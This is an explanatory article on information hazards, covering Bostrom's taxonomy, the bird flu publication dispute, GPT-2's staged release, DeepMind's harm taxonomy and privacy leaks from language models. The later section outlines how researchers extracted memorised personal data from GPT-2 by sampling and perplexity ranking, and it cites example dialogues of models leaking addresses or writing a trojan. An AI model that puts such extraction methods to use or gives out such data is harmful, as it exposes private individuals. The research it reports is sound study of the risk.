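# Information hazards and language models: from leaked personal data to help with weapons

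## The concept of an information hazard and its use in biology

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus and a list of people who attended a political meeting can both pose this risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted the risks into about thirty kinds, which cover cases as different as stolen weapons designs and spoiled film endings.

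Biologists and biosecurity specialists often apply the idea to research findings that could help someone make a weapon. People working on artificial intelligence also often apply it to language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. The AI company DeepMind adopted the term in 2021 mainly for models that leak or infer private facts about people. Developers and lawmakers now worry mostly about models that help people build weapons or attack computers.

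### What counts as an information hazard

The full definition covers a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" which "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The harm never has to occur. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with large-scale risks, gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous. Writing the paper can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The group does want people to have a specific reason to suspect danger before they use the label, since otherwise it would apply to all of biology. It also says that people often wrongly reserve the term for knowledge that hurts the person who learns it. Bostrom's list includes a few hazards of that kind, such as hearing the score of a match before watching the recording, but a weapon design mostly hurts people who never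 read it.

Bostrom excludes false information because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. He wants a vocabulary for the harms of true information, which people overlook because they generally presume that truth does good. He also excludes commands. A dictator who orders an invasion conveys some information, but the harm has little to do with what the soldiers learn.

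Because this definition covers only true information, a chatbot that recites someone's real criminal record creates an information hazard. Inventing a record may ruin the person's life, but it counts as a different kind of harm. Whether something is a hazard also depends on whose harm is considered. When the police find out where a criminal is hiding, the criminal suffers. Bostrom would not ordinarily call that a risk, though he allows that it is one from the criminal's point of view.

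### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom first sorts information hazards into six types by the form in which the information passes from one person to another. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all a well-prepared developer needs, because competent physicists can work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because once one country has exploded a bomb, every other country knows that the effort can succeed.

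An *attention hazard* can arise even when every relevant fact is already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the effective ones, and anyone who points to a potent one shortens the search. Defenders routinely do this, as when a government that talks mostly about viral attacks signals to its adversaries that viruses look more promising than conventional explosives. Censors also draw attention to what they try to suppress. *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

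The other three modes have played a smaller part in debates about weapons and privacy. A *template hazard* comes from an example that people copy, often without noticing, as when someone picks up bad habits from the people around them. A *signaling hazard* comes from what an act suggests about the person doing it. A serious scholar who takes up a topic popular with cranks may look like a crank, so good scholars stay away and an important subject can go unstudied. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can trigger states of mind that a dry account would not.

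Attention hazard makes it hard to set a clear rule about what to publish. Bostrom argues that facts can be public for years before anyone dangerous notices them, which is his answer to the usual defence of publishing something risky, that the facts are already public. But his argument has no obvious limit, because almost any discussion of a danger draws some attention to it, including a discussion of how to prevent it. He admits that studying a risk might do more harm than good, and offers little more than the hope that on balance it does not.

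### Enemies, progress and databases

The second classification is by effect, and three of its categories are directly relevant to what later happened with AI. *Enemy hazard* is the risk that information will strengthen an enemy or potential enemy. The standard example is military research. A country invents a weapon, spies or imitators obtain the design, and the weapon is used against that country in the next war. Bostrom concludes that a country already far ahead may do better to slow its military research, because discoveries it cannot keep secret move both sides towards more destructive wars without widening its lead.

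*Development hazard* is the risk that progress in a field of knowledge creates capabilities that somebody may use badly, even if there is no particular enemy. The physicists whose basic research laid the foundations for the atomic bomb often wanted only to make discoveries, but the two bombs dropped on Japan killed perhaps 200,000 people. Bostrom thought that biology might be in a similar position to physics before the war. Machines for synthesising DNA were improving and becoming easier to obtain, and the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public. Each genome is a data hazard, and better synthesis machines make both more dangerous even if nobody publishes anything new.

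An *information infrastructure misuse hazard* is the risk that an information system will serve a harmful purpose even if it works exactly as its builders intended. People who object to a large government database often fear that it will break down or that hackers will get in. Bostrom adds that a worse government may inherit a working database from one that deserved trust. He extends the point to firms such as Google, which hold personal information on hundreds of millions of users. He asks how useful it would have been for a "twenty-first century Stalin" to search citizens' old emails and search queries, many of them written before he took power, when his enemies had no reason to be careful.

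Both of the later AI meanings were therefore already present in 2011. A language model that helps a stranger work towards a weapon presents an enemy hazard, or a development hazard if one considers everyone who might ask. A model that has absorbed personal data and gives it out on request loosely resembles the database of citizens. Both gather scattered personal facts, which were safe partly because they were scattered, into one system that answers questions. However, a state builds such a database to look people up, whereas a company that trains a chatbot seldom wants it to recite anyone's telephone number.

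### When to do nothing

Bostrom catalogues thirty ways in which true information can cause harm, but he recommends very little suppression. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response". Even with every hazard counted, the benefits of information may so far exceed its harms that society spends too little on finding and sharing it, and ignorance is often the greater danger. When a response is needed, censorship is one option among several. A funder can put less money into a line of research. Sometimes partial information causes the harm, and the remedy is to supply the rest.

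Bostrom is also suspicious of people who ask for secrecy. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that officials with access to secrets gain status from them, so it is no surprise when they see publication as a threat. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

The paper ends by describing two opposed policies without choosing between them. Under the first, universities would give up their unqualified commitment to the pursuit of truth and decide which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which to actively impede. Because scholars tend to think well of their own fields, outsiders would have to take part in these decisions. The second policy would keep the commitment to free inquiry. Its supporters can accept that some truths do harm, as long as they also believe that trying to control research would do more. Bostrom suggests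 that the strongest reason for refusing all exceptions may itself be an information hazard, namely that every convenient exception weakens a fragile norm of truthful reporting.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had to choose between openness and restraint that same year. The H5N1 influenza virus, known as bird flu, had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, 2018). Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. Both used ferrets, the usual substitute for humans in influenza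 research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*.

The US government, which had funded the work through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The government had created the board after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Its members held security clearances, but it had no legal power to stop a paper. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals cut key parts of both manuscripts, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced the board's advice that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a malicious reader repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and hold back the data. The government promised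 to work on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. Both journals agreed to the cuts, *Science* on condition that the government produce a written plan for sharing the missing details.

The agreement then broke down. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this type, which lasted about a year (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva called for full publication, in a statement signed by 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. The two virologists revised their manuscripts and presented further data. At the end of March the board met again and reversed its position, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for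 communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out the reasons on each side. The majority judged the data "not immediately enabling". The mutations in the revised manuscripts did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and the majority opposed publishing any information that would enable such a virus. New field evidence also suggested that knowledge of the mutations could help health agencies monitor the strains circulating in birds and choose vaccine stocks. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

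Six members read the same Fouchier manuscript and came to the opposite conclusion. They thought the modified viruses appeared to spread by the respiratory route and to be about as pathogenic as the parent strain, so the paper could directly help someone misuse them. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve along quite different paths in nature, in which case attention to the laboratory mutations could distract the people monitoring it. They thought existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible virus in real time, before it had spread.

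The board also had a practical reason for its reversal, according to Ken Berns, a member. He told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. It is hard to say how much of the reversal came from a lower estimate of the danger and how much from the lack of a channel. The board's written findings begin with the danger, but they also call the need for controlled access critical. Without it, the board could only choose between publishing the details for everyone and withholding them from everyone, including health agencies.

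On 19 April the government accepted the new advice. In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) wrote that the information had clear value for public health and had to reach the people who could use it. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* printed Fouchier's on 22 June. In *Special Issue*, the editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts (2012), noted that the data were now freely accessible after more than eight months of controversy. He counted the publicity as a gain because it had made people all over the world more aware of the threat. But eight months of headlines about the danger of one particular virus are also a clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because some of the people who read them may have wanted to misuse it.

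In March 2012 the US government adopted a more lasting remedy, which was to screen research at the proposal stage. Under this policy, funding agencies review proposals that involve both at least one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and at least one of seven worrying kinds of experimental result. Epstein points out that the policy would have caught the H5N1 studies before they were funded, but that it and its successors up to 2024 apply only to government-funded research.

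### The unilateralist's curse

An advisory board can only persuade, so either journal could have ignored its advice, and a virologist elsewhere with a similar result had no obligation to follow it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes such situations. Suppose that several scientists hold the same dangerous finding, any one of them can release it, and all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do more harm than good, the finding stays private only as long as nobody's estimate is too optimistic.

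Call the number of scientists *N*, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them wrongly decides to publish. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 20 scientists each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release a finding, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one of them releases it. The chance of release is 23% with five scientists and above 99% with a hundred. If the same 20 people, with the same individual error rate, followed a majority vote instead, the chance of a wrong release would be less than one in a billion.

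Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards publication. People err towards caution as often as towards rashness, but publication depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, which tends to exceed the truth by more in larger groups. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the staff were wrong. In biology, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was another example.

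As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people who find that they could act alone should become less willing to do so, by about enough to cancel the excess. They can talk to the others first, though that is awkward when talking would spread the hazard. Without talking, each scientist can work out what to believe if all the others have considered publishing and decided against it, because being the only optimist in a group is evidence of having made a mistake. In one version of their model, a single scientist should publish whenever the estimated value of publication is above zero, but with four scientists, each should publish only when the estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero.

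The 64% figure deserves some caution because it assumes independent errors, and virologists who trained in the same laboratories and read the same journals will often be wrong together. If all 20 shared a single judgement, the chance would fall to 5%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that people who know they are fallible will already hold back. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. They also acknowledge that the same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If each of 20 reviewers has a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, 64% of the papers that ought to be published will be blocked.

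### Harm beyond what is already available

Lewis and colleagues applied Bostrom's definition to biosecurity and argued against weighing openness and secrecy on a single scale. Most biological findings can help both doctors and attackers, so classifying them as safe or dangerous is of limited use. The danger also depends on who might use a finding. A rogue state may be able to exploit one that would be useless to a lone terrorist. Keeping an easy finding secret gains little when the likely adversaries are few and skilled, because they will probably rediscover it, but secrecy may matter more when they are many and unskilled, since most of them might never make even an easy finding on their own.

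Publicly renouncing biological weapons, or warning about them, can also encourage others to develop them. When governments renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought such weapons useful and built its own. American alarm about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

Besides the influenza papers, Lewis and colleagues examine one case about the risks of publishing and another about the risks of secrecy. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the same technique might defeat the smallpox vaccine. Defenders answered that the paper warned other laboratories against making something similar by accident, and some experts credited it with prompting work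 on smallpox drugs. In 2013, a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's consent, the team withheld the genetic sequence, which also kept most other groups from working on a treatment. Secrecy delayed the correction of a mistake, because other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin only when they finally obtained the bacterium.

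Lewis and colleagues draw three recommendations from these cases. Scientists and funders should try to foresee hazards before the work begins. They should weigh how much the information would help good actors against how much it would help bad ones. They should also disclose it in the way that most favours good actors, for example by checking who gets access or by leaving out how someone might misuse a result. Papers seldom convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, and this makes misuse harder. But Lewis and colleagues warn that such barriers may not last as science becomes more accessible.

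Their rule for identifying the worst cases has had the most lasting influence. It assigns a high level of risk to information that provides "a significant capacity to cause harm over what is already widely available". A dangerous project usually needs many pieces of knowledge, and the hardest one to find, which may well be tacit, is the most hazardous to reveal. Information is also especially hazardous when it can replace a resource that an attacker lacks. This description would later fit a chatbot able to coach a beginner through laboratory work. The rule conflicts somewhat with the idea of attention hazard, because a fact that anyone can look up adds nothing by this measure, yet a person who does not know which fact to look up may gain a good deal from having it pointed out.

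### Language model, CBRN, uplift and baseline

Writers on AI have standard terms for this comparison. A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It can now often use other software too, for instance to run code or browse the web. *CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and usually refers to weapons. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with a model than without it. The *baseline* is what the person could do without the model, usually with internet search alone. If 10 novices in 100 can complete a task with a search engine and 15 in 100 can do so with a model, the uplift is five percentage points. Researchers measure uplift with experiments roughly like this. A specialist who already knew how to do the task would get no uplift from the same answers.

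## DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language model harms

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI faced a choice much like the one the journals had faced over bird flu. Its language model GPT-2, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

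### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, lists four feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI worried mainly that a program could produce in bulk what propagandists and fraudsters had to write by hand. Most of that text would be false, so it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. The model itself fits the definition better. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file can run it, much as anyone with a blueprint can try to build from it.

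OpenAI released the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. The company began calling this a "staged release" only in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold the full model.

The intervals gave OpenAI and four outside research groups time to look for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted possible attackers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and highly skilled groups with long-term plans, some of them working for governments. They watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse and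 only a few explicit plans. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. This looks like a small case of Bostrom's attention hazard, since OpenAI's warning had drawn the model to the attention of some of the people it was worried about. The most capable attackers are hard to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, so the findings are less reassuring about groups working for governments than about spammers.

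Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI concluded that the last step added little, which was part of its reason for releasing the full model. This is an early form of the baseline question, with a smaller model as the baseline instead of a search engine. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps can pass the test even if they add up to a large one. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, found that extra training on extremist material could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

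Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, record that many prominent researchers openly criticised OpenAI. Zachary Lipton, for example, suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a way to create hype. The digital rights group EFF objected to hints of danger without proper support. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with computer security, where people who find a flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also meant to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By August OpenAI had spoken to more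 than five groups that had replicated the model. With that many groups able to publish, the unilateralist's curse applies, because the model becomes public if even one group is optimistic enough to release it.

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to different beliefs about the risks of openness and secrecy, whether restricting release works, and how dangerous later systems will be. GPT-2 offers only weak evidence that restricting release works. Delay helps most when defenders use the time to prepare, but after nine months OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company thought a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. The staged release is easier to defend as preparation for more dangerous systems, because OpenAI also wanted it to be a test case for developers of more powerful models. But a staged release still depends on keeping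 the model's weights secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after it first opened access.

### Six areas and 21 risks

By 2021 there were language models much larger than GPT-2, and researchers worried about more than fake text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021), published that December by 23 researchers at DeepMind, sorts the harms into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms.

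Within these areas the authors describe 21 risks. They mark eleven as observed, meaning already well documented, and ten as anticipated, meaning that further analysis is needed to establish how likely they are. All four malicious uses are marked as anticipated, including cheap disinformation, which had been a main fear about GPT-2. A college student had already used GPT-3, its successor, to write a blog post that reached first place on the website Hacker News, and few readers noticed that a program had written it. The authors seem to have wanted more evidence than a demonstration like this before marking a risk as observed.

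The taxonomy groups the risks largely by how the harm comes about. An information hazard arises when a model produces "private or safety-critical information" that its training data contains or allows it to infer. A misinformation harm arises when the output is false, misleading or of poor quality. Malicious use is when a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. The taxonomy mainly covers risks from operating models and does not weigh them against benefits, so it cannot show whether a particular risk is worth taking.

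### The three information hazards

Weidinger and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition, and their opening examples are almost as broad as his. Telling someone how to avoid taxes, exploit another person or cover up a crime may harm the person who asks or help them harm others. A business can suffer when a model reveals its trade secrets, and a patient can suffer on learning a diagnosis, even if nobody makes a mistake or means any harm. The three specific risks that follow are narrower, and two concern privacy.

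A model can leak private information. In the paper's invented example, a user asks for the address and telephone number of a named Facebook employee, and the model replies with a street address in San Jose. The employee may never have published the address, because training data can include leaked records and details posted by others. Weidinger and colleagues compare the effect to doxing, the deliberate publication of someone's personal details, often to humiliate or intimidate them. They note that search engines already make such details easy to find, but they do not estimate how much a model adds. Leaking private information is the only one of the three risks that they mark as observed. Researchers had already extracted personal details from GPT-2, and a Korean chatbot had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

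A model can also infer private information correctly, even if that information appears nowhere in its training data. In the taxonomy's example, a user asks about a politician's personal life, and the model answers that, judging by stated preferences and social media posts, the politician seems to spend most of their time in Marseille, often consults escort services and has two children whom they refuse to recognise publicly. The accompanying explanation is mostly about a somewhat different problem, in which a model predicts the religion, income or sexual orientation of the person typing from patterns in data about other people. People can therefore lose privacy without disclosing anything themselves, because others with similar habits have disclosed a lot. An employer or a surveillance agency could use such predictions to discriminate, and incorrect predictions would also harm people.

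The victim may not care whether a model leaked a private fact or inferred it, but the remedies differ. A model that leaks a fact has acted as a "storage device" for its training data, so developers can remove private records from that data or train with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn from a single individual's data. Deleting a person's record does little to stop a model from inferring facts about them from other people's data. Weidinger and colleagues suggest preventing models from making certain kinds of inference, perhaps in particular applications.

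The remaining risk is that a model will leak or infer other sensitive information. For example, a user might ask about NASA's biggest ongoing security vulnerability, and the model might disclose classified information it has inferred from many documents. Weidinger and colleagues think future models may infer military strategies and business secrets in a similar way. This would directly harm an institution, but the harm could spread to anyone who depends on it. GPT-2's training data gives some basis for the worry, since it included programmers' online discussions of code. Such discussions can describe unfixed security flaws, and a model trained on them might reveal those flaws to an attacker.

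This is also the closest the paper comes to stating a baseline. According to the paper, a model could give people information they could not otherwise reach because they lack the data or the tools to search it. That is close to Lewis and colleagues' test of harm beyond what is already widely available. But the paper contains no experiment comparing a person with a model to a person without one.

Some of the information in this part of the list is not secret. A user might ask for the most reliable way to commit suicide. A truthful answer may contribute to a death, and it misses the chance to recommend a helpline, so Weidinger and colleagues call it "correct but poor". A user might also learn of a severe illness from a model when a doctor could have offered support and advice on what to do next. In both cases the user suffers the harm, and a more careful response would do more good than a general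 policy of secrecy.

Weidinger and colleagues suspect that any simple remedy for information hazards would introduce "new forms of censorship" or put useful information out of reach. Transparency can also protect people, and the ethics of keeping a secret vary from case to case. When scientists want to publish a paper or a dataset, someone can examine the case, as the biosecurity board did with the two influenza manuscripts. Weidinger and colleagues fear that this kind of control may be impossible for information that leaks from a language model. The board took months to review two papers, and a similar board could hardly review every answer a chatbot gives.

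### Weapons as computer code

The taxonomy mentions weapons under malicious uses, in a risk about generating computer code. The authors worried that a coding model could help someone write the software for autonomous weapons. In the sample dialogue, a user asks for a trojan, a harmful program that looks harmless, to break into the computer systems of the Panama Canal Authority, and the model supplies code that works or nearly works. The authors thought that code from 2021 models still needed a person to check and correct it. Their main evidence of future danger was a suggestion by the creators of a coding assistant based on GPT-3 that such tools might lower the cost of malware that changes its features to avoid detection.

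The 2021 paper does not mention chemical or biological weapons, and the "viruses" in its abstract are computer viruses. The omission is surprising because the paper takes the term "information hazard" from Bostrom, whose examples of data hazards include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Instructions for making a nerve agent would have fitted easily under "safety-critical information".

The paper's scope may explain the gap. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks from superintelligence and risks they expected to depend on capabilities several years away. In 2021 it was reasonable to think that useful coaching in laboratory work was some way off. Models mixed detailed and correct statements with false ones, and an experimental medical chatbot based on GPT-3 had told a mock patient to commit suicide. But Weidinger and colleagues do not say that they considered biological weapons and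 set them aside, so perhaps nobody raised the subject. They name AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, linguistics and several others among their sources, but not biosecurity. They called their list of risks a snapshot that had probably missed some and would need updating.

### The 2022 version

In June 2022 largely the same group presented a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It keeps the six areas but describes information hazards more narrowly, as harm from spreading "private or sensitive information", and leaves out Bostrom's clause about enabling someone else to cause harm. The main text also drops the examples of avoiding tax, covering up a crime and asking about suicide methods.

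The three information hazards become two: leaking sensitive information, which is observed, and correctly inferring it, which is anticipated. There is a good case for the merger, since the original third risk already covered both leaks and inferences and differed from the other two mainly in whose secret was at stake. But the merger makes institutions' secrets less prominent. The example of NASA's security flaw is gone, and military and business secrets are mentioned in one sentence of a passage otherwise about privacy. The new evidence does include one security problem, a coding assistant that gave out working API keys (codes that let a program use an online service).

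The coding risk no longer includes autonomous weapons and now covers only cybersecurity. The main text omits the warning about censorship and still does not mention chemical or biological weapons. Disinformation is now classed as an observed risk rather than an anticipated one. The abstract still refers to 21 risks, although the headings now add up to 20.

The new version is broader than Bostrom's definition in one respect. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a false guess about someone's sexual orientation can still lead to discrimination if other people believe it. They are right that the victim needs protection either way, but Bostrom's definition covers only true information. By 2022 DeepMind's category had become mostly about privacy, and whether the information was true mattered less than whom it concerned.

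### The same answer to different users

The boundary between information hazards and malicious uses depends on what the user intends. Suppose someone asks a model about unfixed security flaws in a popular program. A programmer might ask to repair them and a thief to exploit them, and the model can give both the same true answer. If the thief uses the answer to break into a computer, the harm is a malicious use. If the programmer carelessly posts the answer online and a stranger exploits it, the harm looks more like an information hazard, because the original request was innocent.

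Weidinger and colleagues do not keep to this boundary themselves. They list the question about the politician as an information hazard, but note beside it that the user intends to bribe, blackmail, stalk or harass. Their discussion of sensitive information also covers malicious users, and another example is a user who wants to know which members of parliament are most likely to respond well to a bribe. Bostrom's definition makes this overlap hard to avoid, because it includes information that enables someone to cause harm, and his enemy hazards usually involve people who mean to cause it. Working code for a trojan would arguably also count as a data hazard, for the same reason a bomb blueprint does.

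Information hazards and malicious uses overlap, but neither area contains the other. A fraudster who uses a model to write thousands of messages in the voice of a victim's relative is a malicious user, but the messages need not reveal any dangerous truth. A model that gives out a stranger's address in reply to an innocent question creates an information hazard without any malicious user. A working weapon design belongs in both areas, because the information is true and the greatest danger comes from someone who deliberately uses it.

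A user's intent is often unclear from the request. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist, which might be for entertainment or for a scam. In the 2022 version they add that finding out the user's intent may be impractical or may itself threaten privacy. A developer could demand identification, store conversations and search them for signs of bad intent. But that would create a large collection of private questions under people's real names, much like the databases that Bostrom feared a worse government might inherit.

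The classification matters because each area suggests different remedies. If the information itself is dangerous, a developer can remove it from the training data or make the model refuse everyone. When the danger comes from the user, the developer can restrict access and monitor use, as the 2022 version recommends for malicious uses, while still letting other people get answers. Weidinger and colleagues allow for combinations because they regard the origin of a risk as only a partial guide to the remedy.

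A developer that can't reliably tell what users intend has to set a policy for everyone who might ask. Suppose a thousand people ask about the same software flaw and one of them is a thief. Refusing all of them may stop the thief, though the thief might find the flaw elsewhere. It also leaves 999 people without an answer, including some who were trying to fix the flaw. Refusing to give out a private address does much less harm, because few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot for it. If people ask about a weapon that could kill thousands, one malicious user in a million might justify refusing everyone, provided the answer would really help that user.

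## Leaked and inferred personal data

A developer can make a chatbot refuse obvious requests for private addresses with little inconvenience to its users. But the model can still reveal an address from its training data when answering a question about something else, and it can sometimes infer where people live from text that never mentions it.

### How a model comes to store text

Language models learn from text by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the loss is

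−[log *f*(x₁) + log *f*(x₂ | x₁) + … + log *f*(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where *f* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is zero only if the model gives the right token a probability of 1 every time. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out, the ideal solution to this task is to memorise the training text.

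A large language model can hold a few passages word for word even if it predicts almost all of its training text no better than new text. Many researchers still assumed that large models memorised very little, because the models showed little overfitting, which means predicting training text much better than new text. After GPT-2 had made about 12 passes through 40 gigabytes of text, its loss on that text was only about 10% lower than on text it had never processed. But this loss is an average over all the text, so a few memorised passages barely change it.

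*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists four things that make memorisation more likely or easier to detect: text that is rare or unique, text that appears many times, a larger model and a longer prompt. Repetition gives the model more chances to store a passage. A rare string such as a telephone number follows no general pattern, so the model can probably predict it only by storing it.

Inference has a different cause, as Weidinger and colleagues recognised when they listed it as a separate risk. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The comment did not name the city, and the model needed only some knowledge of Melbourne's traffic, not a record of the writer. Unlike leaks, which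 can expose only people in the training data, inference can reveal facts about anyone whose writing is given to the model.

### Personal details in GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an outsider could recover a model's training text just by using the model. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of about 200 words each. A third started without a prompt, a third used a setting that made the opening words more varied, and a third continued a few words from a web page.

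To find the memorised passages among the rest, they first used perplexity, which is exp(loss / *n*) for a passage of *n* tokens. The perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives each a probability of one hundredth. Selecting for low perplexity alone mostly turned up dull material, such as a software licence that appears on thousands of pages or one phrase repeated over and over. They had more success looking for passages that GPT-2 predicted much more easily than another program did, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or a file-compression tool. If a compression tool can barely shorten a string but GPT-2 predicts it easily, GPT-2 has probably memorised it.

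The researchers ranked three sets of passages in six ways, which gave 18 lists, and picked 100 passages from near the top of each. They searched the web for exact matches to these 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. The model had memorised 604 of the candidates, about a third, including 67 of the 100 from the best list.

Most of the 604 memorised passages were harmless, such as news headlines and error logs. But 46 contained the names of people outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. GPT-2 had therefore stored personal data, but these counts don't measure how often an ordinary user would come across it, because the team deliberately selected suspicious passages. They also checked only 1,800 of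 the 600,000 samples, so they may have missed many others. Memorised text can also leak without an attack. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do.

### Lee Luda

The chatbot Lee Luda was trained on private messages, whereas all of GPT-2's training text came from the public web. Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, launched Lee Luda on Facebook in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to the AI Incident Database. Weidinger and colleagues cited it for giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

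The messages came from two other Scatter Lab apps. The news site Verdict reported that there were 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, and that the data covered 200,000 children under 14. Scatter Lab had also posted training data containing names on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company apologised five days into the controversy, but said it would delete personal information only for users who asked.

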